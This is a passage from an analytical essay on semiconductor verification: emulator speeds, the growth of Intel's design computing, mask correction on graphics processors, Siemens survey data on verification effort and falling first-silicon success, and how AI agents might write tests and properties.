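Emulators don't always get the newest chips, though. In 2015 Palladium and Veloce still used custom 65-nanometre chips, while ZeBu's standard FPGAs were already at 28 nanometres. A custom emulation chip has only a few customers to pay for its design, so its maker has reason to keep using it for years. Cadence sold Palladium XP2 as a new model with the same 65-nanometre technology as its predecessor. Even so, Siemens may now use custom chips for prototyping too. *Is Custom Silicon Coming for FPGA Prototyping, Too?* (Electronic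 Design, 2026), written by a Siemens employee, argues that large chips are pushing standard FPGAs to their limits and proposes custom chips instead.

### Do AI chips need quadrillions of cycles?

Synopsys says they keep pace. According to its *Turbocharging AI*, checking AI processors and the clusters they run in often takes quadrillions of cycles, a figure the company has repeated in blog posts and announcements. A quadrillion is 10<sup>15</sup>, and the table shows how long that many cycles take.

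| Speed | One machine | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kHz (software simulation of a large processor) | 10,600 years | 106 years |
| 1 MHz (emulator) | 32 years | 116 days |
| 5 MHz (fast emulator) | 6 years | 23 days |
| 50 MHz (NVIDIA's prototype) | 7.6 months | 2.3 days |
| 2 GHz (finished chip) | 6 days | 1.4 hours |

A hundred emulators, each holding the whole design of a chip the size of Telum II, would need over a trillion gates of capacity in total. Synopsys (2023) sold just over 400 billion gates of ZeBu Server 5 capacity to all its customers in the first year. So no company is likely to run a quadrillion cycles of a whole large chip at 1 MHz, though it could reach that total with fast prototypes or by counting runs on parts of the chip.

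The figure is a seller's claim, and Synopsys has not published a calculation behind it. Schirrmeister and De Schutter, who argue for it at greatest length, point to AI models that double in size every four months, larger chips, faster connections and a growing list of things to test before manufacture. These are reasons to expect more cycles, but they don't support a particular number. Their article also doesn't say whether the total is for one chip, one company or the whole industry. Semiconductor Engineering published a near-identical text, *Software-Defined Hardware-Assisted Verification*, and labels it a sponsor's blog.

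Skymizer's results allow a rough check. Its emulator took 20 minutes to produce two tokens (pieces of words) with a small language model, which took 5.2 days in software simulation. At about 1 MHz, 20 minutes is 1.2 billion cycles, or 600 million per token. A 300-token answer would take 180 billion cycles, or about two days. A quadrillion cycles would produce about 1.7 million tokens, or some 5,500 such answers. A company trying many models and many versions of its software before manufacture could use that many cycles, but it could also learn a lot from far fewer. Skymizer's chip is a small one for use outside data centres, and a large AI processor would need fewer cycles per token.

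The largest run a customer has reported is well short of a quadrillion cycles. In April 2026, Siemens and NVIDIA said they had captured tens of trillions of cycles within days on Siemens' FPGA prototypes (Knowles, 2026, *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI*). At 50 MHz, a single prototype would take 2.3 days to run 10 trillion cycles. A quadrillion would require 100 runs of that length, which is plausible over a whole project if many software developers have their own prototypes.

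Many of those cycles would be used to write software and measure speed or power consumption, not to verify the chip. But some of them would also expose faults, and companies don't separate the two uses. If Intel's figure of trillions of cycles for the Pentium and Synopsys's figure of quadrillions are both about right, the number has grown roughly a thousandfold in three decades. Emulators are now only a few times faster than Intel's 14 machines, which ran at 300 kHz, and prototypes are over a hundred times faster, so most companies would have to buy many more machines to run that many cycles.

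## How much computing do chip designers use, and where did the increase come from?

Companies that design chips also run huge numbers of ordinary servers, and Intel has published how many it uses. Its design servers had about 51 times as much computing capacity in 2024 as in 2009, because Intel bought many more machines and better ones. Better machines account for between a fifth and nine-tenths of the growth, depending on whether one measures improvement per processor core, per server or per dollar.

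### Intel's design servers from 2009 to 2024

The figures come from Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues (2025), in *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy*. Intel measures capacity in EDA-MIPS. Here MIPS stands for "meaningful indicator of performance per system", not the usual "millions of instructions per second". A server's score depends on how fast it runs design software. Ten servers that score 20 each have the same total capacity as five that score 40 each.

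| Year | Servers | Cores | Capacity (EDA-MIPS) | Capacity per server | Capacity per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 56,000 | 270,000 | 200,000 | 3.6 | 0.74 |
| 2012 | 39,000 | 450,000 | 530,000 | 13.6 | 1.18 |
| 2016 | 161,000 | 1.17 million | 1.89 million | 11.7 | 1.62 |
| 2019 | 262,000 | 1.92 million | 3.29 million | 12.6 | 1.71 |
| 2024 | 439,000 | 5.89 million | 10.27 million | 23.4 | 1.74 |

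Capacity grew by an average of 30 per cent a year. The 439,000 servers listed here for design alone in 2024 exceed the 430,000 that Intel (2025) reported for the whole company at the start of 2025. Intel may have made the two counts at different times, and the difference is too small to affect the growth rates much.

Intel's engineers ran 45 million jobs a week in early 2014, according to *Intel IT's Data Center Strategy for Business Transformation* (Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues, 2014). By 2025 they were running 308 million a week, or about 500 a second. A job can take a few seconds or several days. If all the cores were busy all the time, the average job took about two hours of one core's time in 2014 and a little over three in 2025.

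### Better machines or more machines

From 2009 to 2024, the number of servers grew 7.8-fold and the capacity of each server grew 6.5-fold, so total capacity grew 51-fold. That is about 5.7 doublings, of which 3.0 came from having more servers and 2.7 from having better ones. Measured in doublings, better servers contributed 48 per cent of the growth.

Counting cores instead of servers gives a much lower share. The number of cores grew 22-fold and capacity per core only 2.4-fold, so better cores contributed 1.2 of the 5.7 doublings, or 22 per cent. The share is lower because the average server went from about 5 cores to 13, and counting servers treats those extra cores as an improvement rather than as more hardware.

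The number of servers is a poor guide to how much hardware Intel bought, because the type of server changed. Between 2009 and 2012 Intel cut the number of servers by 30 per cent while capacity rose 2.7-fold. New processors with several cores made this possible. *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings* (Nallapa, Austin and colleagues, 2009) reports that Intel's 2009 server processors ran chip simulations up to 13 times as fast as its older single-core ones. If the old and new servers each had two processors, the new one had four times as many cores, and each core was up to 3.3 times as fast.

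In 2013 Intel began buying small servers with one processor instead of two. Krishnapura and colleagues compared a server that had two 10-core processors running at 2.8 GHz with one that had a single 4-core processor running at 3.6 GHz. Each core in the small server was 35 per cent faster on Intel's design jobs. A rack held 40 large servers or 140 small ones, and did about 5 per cent less work when filled with small ones. Switching a rack to small servers would therefore more than triple the number of servers without adding capacity.

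Intel preferred the small servers partly because of software costs. Makers of design software charge for each copy in use, and a rack of small servers needed 560 licences instead of 800. According to Achuthan's *Optimizing Electronic Design Automation (EDA) Cost*, Intel typically spends about $4 on licences for every $1 on servers. At that ratio, a company will pay much more for faster cores. Some of the rise in capacity per core after 2012 therefore came from choosing faster models, which Intel could have done without a new generation of processors.

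### Little gain per core since 2019

Capacity per core more than doubled between 2009 and 2019 but rose only 2 per cent in the next five years. Total capacity and the number of cores both tripled in those five years.

Tests by Intel (2024) suggest why. Its engineers ran real design jobs on three generations of its server processors, the newest from 2023. Among 16-core models, which have the fastest cores, the newest ran RTL simulations 20 per cent faster per core than the one two generations older. But processors with more cores usually run each core more slowly. The newest 32-core model was about 12 per cent slower per core than the newest 16-core one, which cancelled most of the gain. A server with 64 of the slower new cores finished a set of simulations 2.1 times as fast as one with 32 of the older, fast cores, so each core did only about 5 per cent more work in the same time.

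RTL simulation also gained the least of the five kinds of job Intel tested. On the same 16-core models, timing analysis ran 29 per cent faster, checks of the layout against the factory's rules 43 per cent faster, and power supply analysis 47 per cent faster. A single capacity figure for all design work may therefore overstate how much newer processors have helped verification.

Intel recommends the models with fast cores for jobs that hold up a project, and those with many cores for running large numbers of tests. Its average server went from 7 cores in 2019 to 13 in 2024, so its own purchases seem to have shifted towards the models with many cores.

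### What the money bought

Measured by spending rather than by the amount of hardware, most of the increase came from better machines. From 2010 to 2024 Intel's design capacity grew 35-fold, while annual spending on the data centres behind it rose by only 33 per cent, so the cost of each unit of capacity fell by 96 per cent. The 35-fold growth equals 5.1 doublings, of which 4.7 (92 per cent) came from cheaper capacity and 0.4 from higher spending.

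The choice of final year matters because spending peaked in 2022, at 2.1 times its 2010 level, and then fell. Capacity had grown 25-fold by 2022, and cheaper capacity accounts for 77 per cent of that growth.

| What one counts | Growth in the amount | Growth in capacity per unit | Share from better or cheaper machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, 2009–2024 | 7.8 times | 6.5 times | 48% |
| Cores, 2009–2024 | 22 times | 2.4 times | 22% |
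| Dollars, 2010–2024 | 1.3 times | 27 times | 92% |

The dollar figure is the most useful of the three for studying feedback. A new processor with twice as many cores for the same price helps the engineers designing its successor, even if no single core is faster. Counting cores makes this improvement look the same as Intel buying more processors.

Processors account for only part of the 92 per cent. Intel also designed servers that let it replace the processor and memory and keep everything else, which cuts the cost of an upgrade by at least 44 per cent. It closed inefficient data centres, improved cooling and automated work that staff used to do. The dollar figures leave out software licences, according to Intel's list of the costs it counts. If licences became more expensive as the number of cores grew, the full cost of design computing fell by less than 96 per cent.

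The power supply to all of Intel's data centres grew from 50 to 133 megawatts over about 13 years, while design capacity grew 19-fold between 2012 and 2024, so capacity per megawatt rose roughly sevenfold. This is much more than the gain per core, so newer processors seem to have helped a great deal by fitting more cores into the same power supply.

Intel's spending stayed between 93 and 115 per cent of its 2010 level until 2018, while capacity grew more than ninefold. Perhaps new designs needed that much more computing, and servers happened to become cheap enough to cover it. But Intel may also have set a roughly constant budget and let its engineers use whatever it bought. For example, the Pentium 4 team left many planned conditions untested and could easily have used more computing. If the budget determines the amount of computing, then the growth in computing shows what Intel could afford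 and is weak evidence of how much a chip needs.

### Growth compared with the chips

Intel's computing capacity for chip design grew 35-fold between 2010 and 2024, while the number of transistors in IBM's largest processors grew 36-fold. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because it compares IBM's processors with Intel's computers. The maximum number of cores in Intel's own server processors grew tenfold, from six in 2009–2011 to 60 in 2023. Intel's computing capacity grew 29-fold between 2010 and 2023, about three times as much, though modern cores are also more complex than older ones.

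These figures fit the slowest growth rule in the earlier table of simulation work, under which the work doubles when the chip doubles in size. If the work had quadrupled with each doubling, 36-fold growth in chip size would have needed about 1,300 times as much computing, far more than Intel had. Either the work grew more slowly, or engineers limited it with better methods, moved it to emulators or left more of it undone.

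Foster's projection that verification effort would grow 1,024-fold in a decade is even further from what happened. Intel's design capacity grew 16-fold between 2009 and 2019, and at its average rate since 2009 it would take 26 years to grow 1,024-fold. The comparison doesn't prove the projection wrong, because Foster assumed that methods wouldn't improve, but it shows that a large chipmaker could keep designing processors with about a sixtieth of the projected increase in computing.

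### Correcting the masks

Some of Intel's design computing simulates the factory instead of the chip. The factory shines light through each mask, but the smallest features are too fine for the light to reproduce exactly. Lines come out too wide or too narrow, and sharp corners come out round. In a process called optical proximity correction, engineers change the shapes on the mask so that the printed result is closer to the intended design.

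Software corrects the mask by trial and error. It divides the edges of every shape into short sections and simulates the image the mask would print. Where the image differs from the intended shape, the software moves those sections and simulates again. If a line would print too short, for example, the software lengthens it on the mask. The longer line may change how its neighbours print, in which case they need correcting again.

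Nallapa and colleagues reported that Intel needed 16,000 to 23,000 jobs to correct each complex layer in 2009. One correction run took 30 servers with 2006 processors 11 minutes and 41 seconds. Six servers with 2009 processors finished a similar run in 10 minutes and 25 seconds, using about a quarter of the power. Each new server did the work of between five and six old ones.

Krishnapura and colleagues report that Intel's computing capacity for tapeout grew 631-fold between 2005 and 2024, or 40 per cent a year. They write that the computation needed grows exponentially with each new manufacturing process. But capacity growth has slowed, from 30-fold in the seven years to 2012 to 21-fold in the next twelve. The later increase amounts to 29 per cent a year, almost the same rate as for Intel's design capacity as a whole. The 631-fold figure may not measure growth in EDA-MIPS, because Intel's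 2014 paper labels the measure as CPU hours per day.

Mask correction is well suited to graphics processors because light passing through one part of a mask affects only nearby shapes. Software can therefore split the mask into many small areas and do the same calculations on all of them at once. NVIDIA estimates that a typical set of masks takes 30 million or more hours of CPU time, which would keep 10,000 CPUs busy for over four months. It sells software called cuLitho that moves the work to graphics processors, and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began putting it into production in 2024.

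AnandTech's *NVIDIA's 'cuLitho' Computational Lithography Adopted By TSMC and Synopsys For Production Use* reports that TSMC and NVIDIA, in their shared work, measured speedups of almost 60 times for conventional masks, whose shapes have right-angled corners, and 45 times for masks with curved shapes, which can print more accurately. NVIDIA says that 350 of its H100 systems can replace 40,000 CPU systems. It had earlier said that 500 were needed, according to DatacenterDynamics' *TSMC and Synopsys use Nvidia cuLitho in chip production*, so better software seems to have increased the gain on the same hardware.

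NVIDIA and Siemens announced in October 2026 that Siemens' mask software ran up to 12 times as fast when combined with cuLitho, according to a South Korean newspaper article (이, 2026, *엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속*).

Speedups of 45 or 60 times are far larger than any Intel measured between generations of its own processors, but they came from switching to a different kind of chip, which a company can do only once. They also apply to mask correction, which starts when the design is finished. Faster mask correction can bring first silicon forward and shorten a respin, and it may free some servers for verification, but it doesn't reduce the number of cycles that engineers have to simulate.

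### More chips and other kinds of work

Intel's 51-fold growth in computing covers all of its chip projects. Nallapa and colleagues describe many designs in progress at once, each needing more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for several quarters. If the number of projects grew, the computing available per project grew less than 51-fold.

The total also covers synthesis, layout, timing analysis and mask correction. Intel's figures don't separate these from verification, and a change in the mix could greatly alter the estimate of verification's growth. If Intel had twice as many designs in progress in 2024 as in 2009, and verification's share of the computing had fallen from 60 to 40 per cent, computing for verification would have grown 17-fold per design, or 21 per cent a year. If the number of designs had stayed the same and the share had risen from 40 to 60 per cent, it would have grown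 77-fold, or 34 per cent a year.

The server figures don't count emulators either. A company that moves long tests from servers to emulators needs less server capacity for the same chip. Krishnapura and colleagues report that faster local storage, better scheduling and other changes also let engineers run up to 49 per cent more jobs on the same computing capacity. Better simulators and proof tools may have further increased the work done on each server. So the amount of verification that Intel's engineers completed could have grown faster than their server capacity.

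Intel may not be typical. It makes many of its own chips, so it has to correct its own masks, while a company that hires TSMC can leave that to the factory.

### AMD and rented computers

AMD's published figures are less detailed than Intel's. Computerwoche's undated article *AMD consolidating data centers with cloud, hardware upgrades* describes a shared worldwide server network with 120,000 cores, which AMD's engineers tried to keep almost fully busy. Intel had more than twice as many design cores in 2009. This single AMD figure isn't enough to work out how fast the company's computing grew.

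In 2022, AMD agreed to run some of its design work on Google's cloud in addition to its own data centres, according to insideHPC's *AMD to Use AMD EPYC-powered Google Cloud's C2D VM Instance for EDA* (2022). Some of the rented machines use AMD's EPYC processors, so AMD rents its existing chips from Google to design new ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Rents Its Own Chips From Google to Design New Chips*, the company designs dozens of chips in parallel but doesn't always need its full computing power.

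Renting computers suits verification because demand rises and falls sharply. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that engineers wait for results when a company has too few servers, while a company with enough for its busiest weeks leaves many idle at other times. AWS rents out computers, so it has an interest in making this point. Intel, however, has so far found owning servers much cheaper. It estimates that a unit of design computing in 2024 would have cost about five times as much in a public cloud, partly because it keeps its own servers so busy.

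## Does verification take a growing share of engineers' work?

Verification's share of engineers' work rose between 2007 and about 2010 and has been roughly level since, according to the industry's main series of surveys. It takes about half of a project's time and perhaps three-quarters of the engineers' effort, counting the checking that designers do themselves. With roughly the same share of effort, far fewer projects now get a chip right the first time.

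### Where the 70 per cent figure comes from

Articles about verification often begin with the claim that it takes 70 per cent of the effort of designing a chip. An early example is *A Recipe for Multi-Million Gate ASIC Verification* (James, 1999), a conference paper by an engineer at Qualis Design. James wrote that verification was "now estimated to be up to 70%" of the overall effort, but didn't say who made the estimate or how. James also wrote that each line of RTL needs five to ten lines of verification code. That would make verification 83 to 91 per cent of the code, so the 70 per cent doesn't seem to come from counting lines.

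Another Qualis employee told a panel in 2002 that verification took up to 70 per cent of the design task (Goering, 2002, *Verification gets no respect, panel says*). Andreas Bechtolsheim of Cisco put it at 80 per cent of development time at a seminar sponsored by companies in which he had invested (EE Times, 2001). Bacchini and colleagues quote an analyst's estimate of 30 to 70 per cent of the schedule, depending on the size of the design. Bergeron (2006), in *Writing Testbenches using SystemVerilog*, put it at 60 to 80 per cent of design groups' effort, but he counted all debugging, including a designer's brief look at a chart of signals.

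Some of these figures are shares of effort and others are shares of time, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose five designers work on a chip for 20 months, and 20 verification engineers join them for the last ten. Verification takes half of the schedule but 200 of the 300 engineer-months, or 67 per cent of the effort.

Harry Foster, who leads the Siemens surveys, looked into the 70 per cent claim and wrote in Siemens' *Part 4*, a post on the 2010 survey, that it had never had a reliable source. He answered "No" when asked whether his own data could confirm it. Jalan (2012), in *Verification claims 70% of the chip design schedule!*, thought that engineers believed the figure because they had heard it for almost two decades, but guessed that it had become true because verification teams had so many more tasks. A more recent article in Semiconductor Engineering repeats the claim and cites a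 report by Cadence.

### What the surveys found

Siemens' chip-design software business has published survey results covering 2007 onwards. Foster's team writes the questions and analyses the answers, and a separate company, Wilson Research Group, has run the surveys since 2010. The surveys follow the wording of two earlier ones by Collett International Research. The second of these, in 2004, had 201 participants, all in North America.

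Foster's survey asks about the share of project time spent on verification, the largest number of engineers on the project at any point, and how those engineers divide their days. It doesn't ask people directly how much effort they spend on verification because, as Siemens' *Part 5*, on the 2012 survey, explains, they have read "seventy percent" so often that many would repeat it. The survey answers are still estimates, and the familiar figure could also influence what people say about project time.

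The table gives averages for chip projects, mostly from Foster (2020), *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*. Ranges show where Siemens' publications give conflicting figures, or where one gives a mean and another a median.

| Year | Project time spent on verification | Design engineers | Verification engineers | Verification engineers per design engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
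| 2007 | 46–50% | 7.8 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 2010 | 55–56% | 8.1 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| 2012 | 56% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| 2014 | 56–57% | 10.1 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| 2016 | 54–55% | 10.5 | 11.6 | 1.1 |
| 2018 | 53% | 10.5 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 2020 | 56% | 10.3 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| 2022 | – | about 12 | about 12 | about 1 |
| 2026 | roughly half | – | – | – |

Verification's share of project time rose by somewhere between five and ten percentage points from 2007 to 2010 and then stopped rising. The number of verification engineers kept growing by more than 12 per cent a year until 2014 and then levelled off too. Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2018 survey calls the steady share of time "remarkable", because designs had become larger and more complex.

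The "roughly half" for 2026, from Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), covers FPGA projects as well as chips, unlike the earlier 56 per cent. FPGA projects spend less time on verification because engineers can correct the logic after loading it. In 2020, FPGA projects averaged 51 per cent, and the average for all participants was about 54 per cent. The share may therefore have fallen slightly or not at all.

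SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, which covers the 2022 survey, reports that verification has taken about 70 per cent of project time since 2008. That contradicts the averages Siemens published for most of those years.

Verification's share also varies widely around the average from project to project. According to Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2022 survey, projects that spend little time on verification mostly combine already verified blocks, while those that spend the most write much of their logic from scratch. A company could therefore cut verification's share by reusing more blocks, without getting any better at checking new ones.

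### Including the designers' own checking

Design engineers also test and debug. They spent 46 per cent of their time on this in 2007, 47 per cent in 2020 and 49 per cent in 2022. The share was higher around 2012, when it reached 53 per cent. (For 2014, Siemens' *Part 8* on that year's survey gives 47 per cent, but the later post on the 2018 survey gives 53, so one of them seems to have the numbers for design and verification the wrong way round.)

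One can combine these figures into a rough share of effort:

share = (verification engineers + design engineers × share of their time spent checking) ÷ all engineers.

This gives 67 per cent for 2007 and (11.4 + 10.3 × 0.47) ÷ 21.7, or 75 per cent, for 2020. The share was already about 75 per cent in 2010 and has stayed within two or three points of that since. So the people who said 70 per cent may have been roughly right about effort, though they had no measurement to support it.

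This estimate is probably somewhat high. It assumes that verification engineers do only verification, and it leaves out the people who plan the chip or lay it out. It also uses peak numbers, and the two groups may peak at different times or stay on the project for different periods. But these problems affect every year, so they are less likely to explain the rise before 2010 or the flat trend afterwards.

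Processor projects may differ a lot from the average. Siemens reports that these projects often have five verification engineers for every design engineer. If the designers also spend half their time on verification, it takes over 90 per cent of the two groups' effort. SemiWiki quotes Foster as seeing similar ratios in chips for cars. Siemens doesn't give earlier ratios for processors, so verification's share of processor work could have grown while the industry average stayed level.

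### How the number of engineers grows with the chip

The 2020 survey also compares projects by the size of the design, leaving out memories.

| Size of design | Design engineers | Verification engineers | Verification engineers per design engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 million gates | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 to 80 million gates | 8.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Over 80 million gates | 16.3 | 17.6 | 1.1 |

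Designs in the largest group have at least 80 times as many gates as those in the smallest, but fewer than four times as many verification engineers. Larger designs contain more copied and reused logic, and their makers can afford better tools. Even so, if engineers' work grew in proportion to the number of gates, a team of five would have to grow to several hundred.

The number of people verifying each chip has also grown slowly. Including designers' checking, the average project's peak verification staff was equivalent to 8.4 people in 2007 and 16.2 in 2020, an increase of about 5 per cent a year. Intel's computing capacity for chip design grew by about 30 per cent a year from 2009 to 2024. The figures cover different groups of projects, but the gap is so large that computing per engineer must have risen a great deal at companies like Intel. Companies seem to have handled larger chips mainly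 by giving each engineer more computing and better methods.

### Fewer chips work the first time

A steady share of effort would be good news if the results had also stayed steady, as they did for a long time. First-silicon success is the share of projects whose first chips can go into production without a respin.

| Survey | Participants | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
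| 2012 | 527 | – | 67% |
| 2016 | 1,738 | 33% | 69% |
| 2020 | 1,492 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | – | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 597 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 604 | 5% | most |

First-silicon success dipped in 2018, recovered by 2020, and has fallen in every survey since. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports the latest drop, from 14.4 to 5 per cent in two years. The share of projects that were late has changed less. It was about two-thirds in every survey from 2012 to 2022 for which the table has a figure, and three-quarters in 2024.

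Of the 604 participants in 2026, 320 worked on chips and the rest on FPGA designs. First-silicon success applies only to chips, so five per cent means 16 of the 320 people. If the true rate were still 14.4 per cent, one would expect about 46, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the drop. But a change in who answered could explain part of it.

Siemens changed how it found survey participants in 2024. Until 2022 it used industry lists, including the members of its own training site, according to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026). Since 2024 it has used a company that supplies survey participants and checks that they have relevant experience. Siemens therefore advises against treating figures from before and after the change as exactly equivalent. However, Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* for 2024 still describes recruitment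 from industry lists.

The fall from 24 to 14 per cent spans this change, so it is the least reliable part of the series. The falls from 32 to 24 per cent and from 14 to 5 per cent each compare surveys that recruited people in the same way, but the mix of participants still changed. In 2020 the proportion of participants from North America dropped from 32 to 21 per cent, and the 2026 survey had more people working on CPUs, graphics processors and AI accelerators. If those chips are harder to get right, first-silicon success would fall even if every kind of project did as well as before.

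Siemens sells verification tools, so it has an interest in the answer. Its *Breaking the Bottleneck* describes a growing gap between chips and the ability to verify them, and offers Siemens software as the solution. Other sellers also use the survey. An article in Semiconductor Engineering quotes the 14 per cent figure before introducing a set of AI tools. However, Siemens did not use its own customer list for the surveys, at least through 2024, and it has published reassuring results as well as alarming ones. Its *Part 8* on the 2016 survey concluded that the industry "isn't getting any worse" in the time it spends on verification.

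### Is verification falling behind, or covering more?

One explanation is that chips have outgrown the methods for checking them. Foster took roughly this view of the 2024 results in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, saying "What we're doing is not working" and calling for a large increase in productivity. In the same article, Matt Graham of Cadence describes companies that used to make one chip every 18 months and now make four or five a year, without hiring enough people to match. At such companies, each chip may get less checking even if it is no harder to verify.

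In his account of the 2026 results, Foster puts more emphasis on what engineers now have to check. A modern chip comes with firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and may also have to resist attackers and keep a car safe when a part fails. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips that fail in real use even though every block is correct, every proof passes and the software starts in an emulator. For example, the power controller might switch off a block just before the firmware needs it, although each meets its own specification.

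These demands were growing before first-silicon success fell sharply. Foster's written report, *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, found that 54 per cent of chip projects in 2020 included security features and 42 per cent worked to a safety standard. Security flaws contributed to 10 per cent of respins that year and safety flaws to 11 per cent. Siemens reports that firmware, safety and security problems were more visible in 2026, although logic errors remained a major cause. This supports the idea that verification has to cover more. But Siemens says its new way of recruiting respondents seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems, who are more likely to know about such problems than an engineer who tests a single block.

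First-silicon success is also a poor measure of functional verification alone. Designers may need a respin because a signal arrives too late, the supply voltage drops or an analogue circuit needs adjusting. In 2020, 41 per cent of respins involved tuning analogue circuits. Siemens' *Part 12* (2019) reports that logic errors became a less common cause of respins between 2012 and 2018, even though first-silicon success fell. Verification of the logic may therefore have improved over that period.

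A team's verification methods can matter more than the size of its chip. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) reports that smaller designs were less likely than larger ones to succeed first time in both 2014 and 2016. Projects that used more of the established verification techniques succeeded more often, and earlier surveys suggest that small projects use fewer of them.

Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A finished chip runs tests far faster than any emulator, so a company that has budgeted for a respin can send the design for manufacture earlier and look for the remaining bugs on real chips. Such a project would count as a failure in the survey, though the company might consider it a success.

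Foster warns that the survey does not show what caused the fall, and that no single change in chips or methods explains it. Chips probably didn't become nearly three times as hard to get right between 2024 and 2026, so I expect several of these explanations to be partly true. Until about 2020, a steady share of effort and a steady success rate suggested that tools and methods were keeping up with larger chips. The results weaken that argument. The share is still steady, but that may only reflect how many engineers companies can hire, and engineers may now be doing some work after manufacture that they would once have done before it.

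### What AI does in verification

If companies can't hire enough engineers, AI could do some of the work. The 2026 survey was the first in the series to report on AI use. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) found that 82.8 per cent of the 604 participants used AI or machine learning beyond trials, but only 9.0 per cent had integrated it broadly into verification. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the 82.8 per cent is not the share of engineers who use AI agents, which are systems that plan a task, run other software and decide what to do next from the results.

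Participants most often used AI to trace the causes of failures, write tests and testbenches, and analyse which parts of a design the tests had exercised. The two-bit counter from the first section illustrates all three tasks. Its faulty reset works when the counter is at 0 or 3, but sends it from 1 to 2.

An agent that writes tests can start from a record of what engineers have already tried. If nobody has switched on reset while the counter is at 1 or 2, the agent writes a test for each case and runs both in a simulator. When the test at 1 fails, the agent can also trace the failure. The counter went to 2 instead of 0, so the upper bit is wrong. The agent then finds the line of RTL that sets the upper bit, which doesn't include reset.

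In formal verification, an AI agent can turn a sentence of the specification, such as "reset returns the counter to zero", into a property that a proof tool can check. Because the tool does the proof, an AI's mistake can't make a false property pass, but the AI can propose the wrong property. If it works from the faulty RTL instead of the specification, it might propose "if reset is on, the lower bit becomes 0". The tool would prove this, because it is true of the faulty counter, and the bug would remain. An AI system that writes both the design and its tests poses the same danger, since it may misread the specification the same way both times.

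The number of tests written or properties proved is a poor measure of how useful they are. It is better to put known faults into a design and count how many the AI's tests and properties catch. Engineers also need to know how many false alarms they have to investigate and how much computing the AI used.

Gains are easier to measure for proof software, because a contest can compare programs on the same problems. The AI-written solvers described earlier did well in such comparisons, though their gains on real circuits were smaller. Better solvers let engineers prove more properties in the same time, but someone still has to choose the right properties to prove.

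### How much labour could AI save?

The survey's participants named higher productivity and faster debugging as the main benefits of AI. Their main obstacles were connecting it to existing tools, finding good enough data, and trusting or understanding its answers. Cost was not among them. The survey responses suggest that many teams find AI useful for individual tasks, but they don't show how many hours it saves.

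Sellers promise larger improvements. Semiconductor Engineering's article on the 2024 survey reports improvements "from days to minutes" in some cases, alongside a talk by Sassine Ghazi, the head of Synopsys. In September 2026 Synopsys introduced Autopilot, a set of seven specialised agents that work with a customer's own AI models, and planned to release it generally by the end of the year (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Even if one task does shrink from days to minutes, the whole project may speed up much less.

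Debugging is verification engineers' largest single task. It took 39 per cent of their time in 2016, 41 per cent in 2020 and 47 per cent in 2022. The table shows how faster debugging would affect a verification engineer who spends 47 per cent of the time on it, if nothing else changed.

| Speed of debugging | Time for the same work | Work done in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 100% | 1.0 times |
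| Twice as fast | 77% | 1.3 times |
| Ten times as fast | 58% | 1.7 times |
| Instant | 53% | 1.9 times |

Even instant debugging would not quite double how much work the engineer can do. A larger gain requires AI to speed up planning, building testbenches and writing tests as well. This may be why the gap between 82.8 and 9.0 per cent matters, since a team that uses AI for one task saves time only on that task.

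AI could also add to the work of verification. The companies that sell AI for writing tests also sell it for writing RTL. If designers can produce new logic twice as fast but verification engineers can check it only 1.3 times as fast, verification will take a larger share of the effort.

### Fewer engineers or more simulation?

An AI agent that writes tests saves labour, but a computer still has to run them. Suppose a team writes 1,000 tests a week and each takes one core an hour to simulate. If AI makes the engineers five times as fast at writing tests, they can write the same 1,000 in a fifth of the time, and the simulation still takes 1,000 core-hours. Or they can spend as much time as before and write 5,000 tests, which take 5,000 core-hours. The second choice is tempting for a team that has not covered everything it planned to, like the Pentium 4 team, which had roughly 310,000 untested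 conditions.

Agents can also reduce simulation. A well-chosen test may replace thousands of random ones, and IBM once cut the simulation cycles for a processor to a fifth by writing down what its engineers knew about likely bugs. An agent that has read every past bug report might do something similar. It might also prove a property that engineers would otherwise test for weeks, or find a bug in a small block before the slow simulation of the whole chip. But I expect total demand for simulation to rise, because most teams would like to test more, and engineers' time has been one of the limits.

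A faster computer also helps more when agents do the thinking, because simulation then accounts for more of the time it takes to fix a bug. If a bug takes an engineer four hours of thought and a computer one hour of simulation, a computer that is twice as fast cuts the total from five hours to four and a half, a saving of 10 per cent. If an agent can do the thinking in six minutes, simulation takes most of the time, and the faster computer cuts the total from 66 minutes to 36, a saving of 45 per cent.

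## How do design cycles of several years limit the feedback?

Engineers can't use a new processor to work on its own design until the first chips come back from the factory, and by the time it goes on sale, they are usually well into designing its successor. The processor can still speed up later designs, but the years each design takes rule out the most extreme form of the feedback, in which generations arrive faster and faster without limit.

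### The argument that progress should accelerate

The roboticist Hans Moravec turned the argument into equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had predicted that machines more intelligent than people would bring runaway progress. Moravec let *W* stand for the world's knowledge and *V* for the speed of its computers, and assumed that each added piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so that *V* = e<sup>*W*</sup>.

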